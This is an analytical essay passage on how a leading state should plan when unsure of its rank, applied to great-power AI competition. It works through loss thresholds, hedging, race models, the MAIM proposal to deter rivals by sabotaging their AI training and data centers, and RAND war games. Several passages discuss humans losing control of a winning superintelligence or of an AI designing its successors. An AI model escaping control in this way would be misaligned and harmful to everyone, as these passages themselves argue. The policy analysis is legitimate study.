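The dominant actor puts its chance of being the strongest at 68 percent if it trusts its own estimates, and at 39 percent if it widens their ranges to match a mediocre record of estimating. Whether it should plan on being the strongest also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### The loss threshold

Call the loss from wrongly assuming dominance L1 and the loss from needless caution L2, both compared with what the right plan would have achieved. If p is the chance of being first:

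Expected loss from assuming dominance = (1 − p) × L1

Expected loss from caution = p × L2

Assuming dominance is the better choice if the first loss is smaller than the second, which happens when:

p > L1 ÷ (L1 + L2)

Suppose the loss from wrongly assuming dominance (L1) is 9 and the loss from needless caution (L2) is 3. The threshold is 9 ÷ 12, or 75 percent, so an estimate of 68 percent is too low. At that estimate, the expected loss is 0.32 × 9 = 2.9 from assuming dominance and 0.68 × 3 = 2.0 from caution. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, so 68 percent is high enough but 39 percent is not. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so a government can set a threshold without putting a figure on either one. If it judges that wrongly assuming dominance would be nine times as bad as needless caution, it should be at least 90 percent sure that it is the strongest before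 assuming so.

With the same losses of 9 and 3, an actor that could learn its rank for certain would reduce its average loss by 2.0. Consulting the AI adviser that tends to agree with its client would reduce it by only about 0.1, because a "yes" from that adviser raises the estimate from 68 to 76 percent, barely past the threshold.

L1 also depends on how low an actor ranks when it is not first. If errors are fully shared, the dominant actor has a 91 percent chance of being first but otherwise comes last. If coming last meant a loss of 40 instead of 9, the threshold would rise to 93 percent, so a 91 percent chance would be too low.

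### One decision at a time

A government that decides once that it is the top power, and then applies this to everything it does, will get some decisions wrong, because the losses differ so much. The dominant actor might face these three, with illustrative losses:

- A research program, where overrating itself would cost 1 and holding back would cost 2, has a threshold of 33 percent.
- A fifteen-year defense treaty, with losses of 5 and 5, has a threshold of 50 percent.
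- A war to stop a rising rival, with losses of 30 and 3, has a threshold of 91 percent.

With a 68 percent chance of being first today, the dominant actor should fund the research and stay out of the war. The treaty decision should instead use the chance of still leading years from now, even though 68 percent would be high enough to justify signing. With one rival growing at 5 percent a year, the chance of being first falls to 27 percent after ten years, well before the treaty ends. Similarly, a decision about a war near a rival's coast should use the chance of winning there.

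Decisions that rest on the same estimate also fail together. Suppose the dominant actor makes ten commitments, each acceptable given a 68 percent chance that it is the strongest. There is then a 32 percent chance that a rival is stronger and all ten are at risk at once. A planner should therefore add up the possible losses across all ten before approving the last one.

### When a robust plan is better

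The threshold works well when a staff has a good record of estimating, makes many similar decisions and can survive being wrong about any one of them. It works badly when estimates from equally reasonable methods fall on both sides of it. Such estimates of the dominant actor's chance of being first have ranged from 25 to 91 percent.

A robust plan does tolerably well across the whole range, even if it is not the best at any point. Suppose the dominant actor has a third option, a hedge with a loss of 1 if the actor is first and 2 if it is not. To hedge, the actor might keep some forces in reserve and sign only agreements it can leave. The table gives the expected losses when L1 is 9 and L2 is 3.

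| Chance of being first | Assume dominance | Plan cautiously | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 39% | 5.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 68% | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 91% | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The hedge is the best plan at probabilities between 50 and about 88 percent. Across the range in the table, it is never more than 1.0 worse than the best alternative, compared with 1.9 for caution and 6.0 for assuming dominance. The hedge is therefore a safe choice for an actor that doesn't know which probability is right.

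Robust planning can be overdone. With only two plans to choose from, an actor that always guards against the larger loss will choose the cautious one, even if it is 99 percent sure of being the strongest. The result also depends on which possibilities the actor takes seriously, since somebody can always imagine a worse one. A hedge that gives up little may not exist either, because committing partly to a war is usually worse than fighting it fully or staying out.

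### Five ways to use a lead or do without one

A dominant actor has five broad options, and most governments combine several of them.

| Option | What has to be true | Result if a rival is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Press the advantage | The lead is real, usable and large enough for the contest | The actor starts a contest it may lose |
| Deter | Rivals believe an attack would cost them too much | Deterrence can still hold |
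| Form alliances | Partners share the fear and will pool their forces | Allies make up some of the shortfall |
| Retrench | The actor can leave without a rival filling the gap | The actor has less to defend |
| Negotiate limits | Each side can check that the other complies | An agreement made earlier may hold the rival back |

Only the first option requires the actor to be the strongest. A country with a secure nuclear arsenal can deter a stronger rival from attacking it, although its promise to fight for a distant ally is harder to believe.

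Alliances can also make up for poor estimates. Suppose an ally with a strength of 40 would contribute half of it, giving the dominant actor 120 against each rival. With the original standard deviation of 15, the dominant actor's chance of exceeding all four rivals rises from 68 to 98 percent. With a standard deviation of 25, it rises from 39 to 80 percent, which passes the 75 percent threshold. But the ally will want something in return and may have quarrels of its own. The new alliance may also frighten the rivals into allying with each other.

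Retrenchment has worked fairly often, although many of the states that tried it had capable allies and secure borders. A leading power can negotiate the best terms while it is clearly ahead, but that is also when it is least inclined to negotiate.

Thomas Graham's *America's grand strategy for a multipolar world* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) recommends a mixture of deterrence and negotiation that he calls competitive co-existence. He argues that the United States should stop trying to defeat or transform China and Russia, accept that they have legitimate interests, and manage a rivalry that will not end. He thinks containing rivals and integrating them into an American-led order both require more power than the United States has and lead to overextension.

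Graham describes China as able to challenge the United States in every dimension of power, which is hard to reconcile with Brooks and Wohlforth's counts of advanced weapons. But his strategy doesn't depend on that claim. If the United States follows it and he has overrated China, it will have made some unnecessary concessions. If the United States presses its advantage instead and has underrated China, it may end up in a war between nuclear powers. Someone who thinks the concessions would be a serious loss, for instance because they would include Taiwan, could accept this reasoning and still reject his advice.

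### Signs that should reopen the assumption

An actor that has decided to plan on being first should write down in advance what would change its mind. Useful signs include:

- A rival refuses a modest demand that weak rivals usually accept.
- Two rivals set up a joint command or start using common ammunition.
- A rival's growth stays high for several years after forecasters expected it to slow.
- The actor's own forces fall short of their targets in exercises.
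- More than one in ten of the staff's 90 percent ranges turn out to be wrong.
- Allies begin making separate deals with a rival.

Attaching numbers to a sign makes it harder to explain away. If the losses are equal, the dominant actor needs at least a 50 percent chance of being first to keep its plan. Suppose new intelligence raises the estimate for one rival from 80 to 90, with the standard deviation still at 15. The actor's chance of being first falls from 68 to 56 percent, so it should keep the plan. If the estimate for a second rival also rises to 90, the chance falls to 46 percent and the plan should change.

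The list should include good news as well as bad, because a staff that looks only for bad news will become more cautious whatever the truth is. If a rival's economy stalls, or if it gives way where a strong rival would have resisted, the actor may be more secure than it thought.

### Eight futures for AI

In AI, people disagree even about how to measure a lead. In the Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman suggest a way to plan without settling that dispute. They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. With two possible answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds to plan for.

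| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China racing | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Reach the frontier first, protect it, and try to agree on restraint |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Manage a large lead and slow down for safety |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Prepare defenses against AI that spreads everywhere |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Use a short lead to build safeguards |
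| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Invest for the long term and adopt AI widely |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Turn a comfortable lead into prosperity |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad before Chinese ones |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Make American systems the world's default |

A government using the method picks the world it thinks most likely as its base case and tests each policy against it. It then asks what would limit the damage in the most dangerous worlds, especially World 1, even if those worlds are unlikely. Finally, it sorts policies by whether they work in many worlds, whether it could reverse them, and how much harm they would do if the base case were wrong. For example, strict export controls on chips are essential in World 1, but in World 7 they might achieve little and even hinder sales of American systems abroad. Computing power, energy, skilled people and allies are useful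 in almost all eight worlds. Sullivan and Feldman want a plan ready for each world, and they want intelligence agencies to update the odds as evidence arrives.

Hedging matters because even the most likely world can be improbable. Suppose a planner is 60 percent sure of the answer to each of the three questions and treats them as independent. The most likely world then has a probability of 22 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so a planner who designed a policy for it alone would end up in a different world almost four times out of five. The answers aren't really independent, since Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing at once if the United States reaches superintelligence. This changes the odds, but the planner would still risk having a policy designed for the wrong world.

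None of the three questions in Sullivan and Feldman's matrix covers whether the United States is ahead, which is a gap for a planner unsure of its rank. The essay mentions the possibility that China reaches superintelligence first, but most of its eight worlds start from an American lead. An earlier set of eight scenarios from RAND handles this better because it includes both "Cold War 2," in which many actors develop AGI and China gains, and "The New '90s," in which the United States gains. A government using the matrix could add a fourth question about who leads, though this would double the number of worlds to sixteen.

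Experts disagree too much to give planners a single base case. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 362 people, conducted between April and June 2026. In it, 46 percent expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54 percent expected dozens. Only 10 percent answered near the middle of the scale, so a planner who averaged the answers would prepare for a moderately concentrated world that few respondents expected.

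The same survey suggests some signs to watch for. More than 60 percent of respondents thought a government takeover of a leading lab, or a serious accident, would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands. More than 65 percent thought a major open-source release would spread it. These are the informed opinions of people from the council's own networks, most of whom live in North America.

### Models of a race

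Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, offer a simple model of when two equal countries will race. The country that gets to AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. If only one accelerates, the slower country still gets there first with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does if:

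(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the left side is 2. If c is 1, each country expects 6 when neither accelerates and 5 when both do. But a country that accelerates alone expects 7 and leaves its rival with 3, so both accelerate and end up worse off. If c is 3, a country that accelerates alone expects 5, so a normal pace is stable as long as each trusts the other. Acceleration is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same.

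Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May, let one country be ahead of the other. Each chooses to race toward superintelligence or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Racing makes a country faster, but if a racing country wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control, which costs both countries C. Writing s for the 85 percent chance of safety, a country should pause if its rival pauses and:

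C > W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−b)) × P(rival wins) − 1

It should pause even if its rival races when:

C > s × W ÷ (1 − s) × (e^b − 1) × P(rival wins) − 1

P(rival wins) is the rival's chance if both choose the same policy. The term b is (1 − s) ÷ σ, where σ measures uncertainty. For two equally advanced countries, the formulas give these thresholds for C:

| Case | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
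|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Moderate uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, a pause and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. A smaller prize lowers both thresholds because there is less to gain by cheating. Uncertainty also lowers them because it makes cutting corners less likely to decide who wins. If losing control would be three times as bad as a safe win is good, two countries with moderate uncertainty should each pause whatever the other does, while two with low uncertainty need to trust each other to pause.

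Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in their formulas one of the two countries always wins, so σ measures how much luck determines the winner. They only conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead would also make a pause more stable.

Their formulas imply, surprisingly, that the dangerous combination is two underconfident rivals, whereas in a war it is two overconfident ones. Suppose uncertainty is low, the winner takes everything, and one country is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time if both choose the same policy. The leader should pause, even if its rival races, when C is above about 1.4. The country that is behind should race against a pausing leader unless C is above about 3.6. So if C is 2, two countries that both wrongly think they have this lead will both pause, while two that both think they are behind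 will both race. This makes it worrying that people in Washington tend to underrate the American lead.

An earlier paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), gives a similar warning about information. It models several teams choosing how much safety to sacrifice for speed. In the model, the risk of disaster rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about one another's abilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that giving up some safety would put it in front, so it has more reason to take the risk than a team that doesn't know where it stands.

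Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found a more mixed effect in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). A country that learns its rival is far ahead or far behind has little reason to cut corners, but one that learns the race is close has more reason to do so. Better intelligence about rank can therefore make a race more dangerous, even though it would help two states settle an ordinary dispute. By contrast, Abraham and colleagues think countries can hardly cooperate without information about whether their rivals are keeping an agreement, because each will accelerate if it suspects that the other has.

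All of these models leave out a lot. Real governments don't fully control the companies that build AI, and the value of winning is a guess. The models are more useful for showing which beliefs push countries to race than for predicting whether countries will race.

### The case for racing and its dangers

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for racing on the grounds that a country with a healthy lead has time to be careful. It can spend some of that time on safety work at the most dangerous stage, then use its strong position to set safety rules for everyone. If China won instead, its government might use superintelligence to make totalitarian rule permanent.

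In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a race has three dangers. The United States might lose. The race might cause a war, because AI is hard to count, the two sides may disagree about who is stronger, and each may fear that the other is about to gain a permanent lead. Or humans might lose control of the winning AI, in which case neither country wins.

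Rendall and colleagues also question whether China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, as Aschenbrenner's plan requires. The plan also depends on the United States caring about safety once it gets there, and they see little sign that the current administration does. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

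The plan is also sensitive to errors in measuring the lead. Repeatable estimates run from about three to eight months. In the earlier model of a follower that copies the leader, a leader that stopped completely would take more than eight months to lose a seven-month lead, but only about four months to lose a three-month lead. A six-month pause for safety could therefore be cautious or reckless, depending on which estimate is right.

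Aschenbrenner's strongest argument is that restraint by one side may achieve nothing if the other races anyway. Rendall and colleagues answer that China doesn't seem to be racing. They cite the absence of the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and argue that American companies and officials have done most to promote the idea of a race. Their view fits what China's government has said in public, but Roussel and colleagues note that the head of Alibaba has announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. China's approach could also change quickly, and Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that American talk of a race could start one.

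They see most promise in work that helps whichever country develops advanced AI first. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about technology that prevents the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a Soviet weapon to go off by mistake. A country that learns how to keep AI under control has the same reason to share what it knows. Sharing would be worthwhile whether the country is ahead or behind, although a leader would be reluctant to share the safety research that also makes AI more capable.

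### Deterrence by sabotage

A leader that races to build superintelligence has to expect its rivals to interfere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) center their strategy on deterrence through such interference, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that if one state tries to dominate through AI, others will sabotage its projects, first with covert attacks on model training and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centers. Since every state knows this, none should try. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. If this deterrence works, being first in AI is worth much less, because rivals would stop the leader before it could use its lead.

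Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI development would work. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarizes objections that he and two colleagues raised in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, because AI improves in many small steps that outsiders can't see well. And a state that expects sabotage may hurry, hoping to become too strong to attack.

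Warnings about a rival could be wrong more often than right. As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a rival is about to break away. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would notice 90 percent of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. Only about one alarm in three would be real, so a state that acted on every alarm would usually attack a rival that had not made a bid for dominance.

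Mazarr adds that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backward. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which gave both a reason to wait, whereas MAIM's threat to strike first gives both a reason to hurry.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) is also skeptical that the arrangement would be effective or stable, though the essay speaks only for its author, David Abecassis. The institute has long warned about superintelligence, and its cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky once proposed that countries be willing to bomb data centers that violate an international ban. Any such threat depends on countries seeing a dangerous level of AI coming and stopping it in time. Abecassis also doubts that governments have the foresight to act.

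In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that security officials will understand the stakes, and that a state letting AI design its own successors might lose control of it, which would alarm even its allies. That gives other countries a good reason to want to interfere, but they would still need to know when. In IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims. He puts about a 70 percent chance on the first, that China will see an American bid for superintelligence as a threat to its security. If the other two were equally likely, the chance of all three being true would be only about one in three.

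A leader should still take the threat of sabotage seriously. MAIM may be too unreliable to keep the peace, but a frightened rival might try sabotage anyway, and a one-in-three chance of that is enough to affect a plan.

Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, stay roughly level, and above all make their own societies harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly propose protecting the American AI industry against attack and preparing to counter new weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that a country better prepared for accidents may gain more from AI in the long run than one that merely builds it faster.

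These plans are robust in the sense used above, because hardened power grids and dispersed data centers help both a leader and a follower. But Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed makes that assumption harder to rely on. If one country gained a decisive strategic advantage within months, resilience built for ordinary cyberattacks might not be enough.

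In AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler argues that no country can justifiably be confident of winning, since it doesn't know what its rivals have built, what they have stolen or how AI weapons would perform against countermeasures. He also thinks certainty would be dangerous, because a state sure it was losing might take desperate measures. He recommends joint work on verification and safety standards as no-regrets steps. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together two members of Congress and outside experts in January to look for "no regrets" actions too. The phrase is slightly too strong, since inspections can reveal secrets, but the potential losses are small compared with those from a failed bid for dominance.

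### What officials do with the problem

RAND has tested how people decide under this kind of uncertainty. In two-hour exercises, participants advise the US president during an imaginary AI crisis, with someone playing the national security adviser. According to Girven, RAND has run 52 of these exercises, using nine scenarios.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned that China's leaders had approved a $200 billion program to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked the government for help.

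Participants struggled to tell whether either claim was true and wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. They often favored more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data. Their advice differed mainly according to how valuable they thought a lead was. Those who expected AGI to bring a lasting first-mover advantage wanted aggressive action, even if it destabilized relations with China and bypassed normal government procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

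The first group expected a large loss from needless caution, and the second expected one from a mistaken race. Better estimates of China's progress would not have settled that disagreement, because a 68 percent chance of an American lead can be above one person's loss threshold and below another's.

Six runs with invited participants cannot show what a real government would do or which advice was better. But Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) also found, drawing on 43 sessions of a different game called Intelligence Rising, that races were destabilizing and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Their evidence comes from the people who ran the games, and those people's rules helped shape the results.
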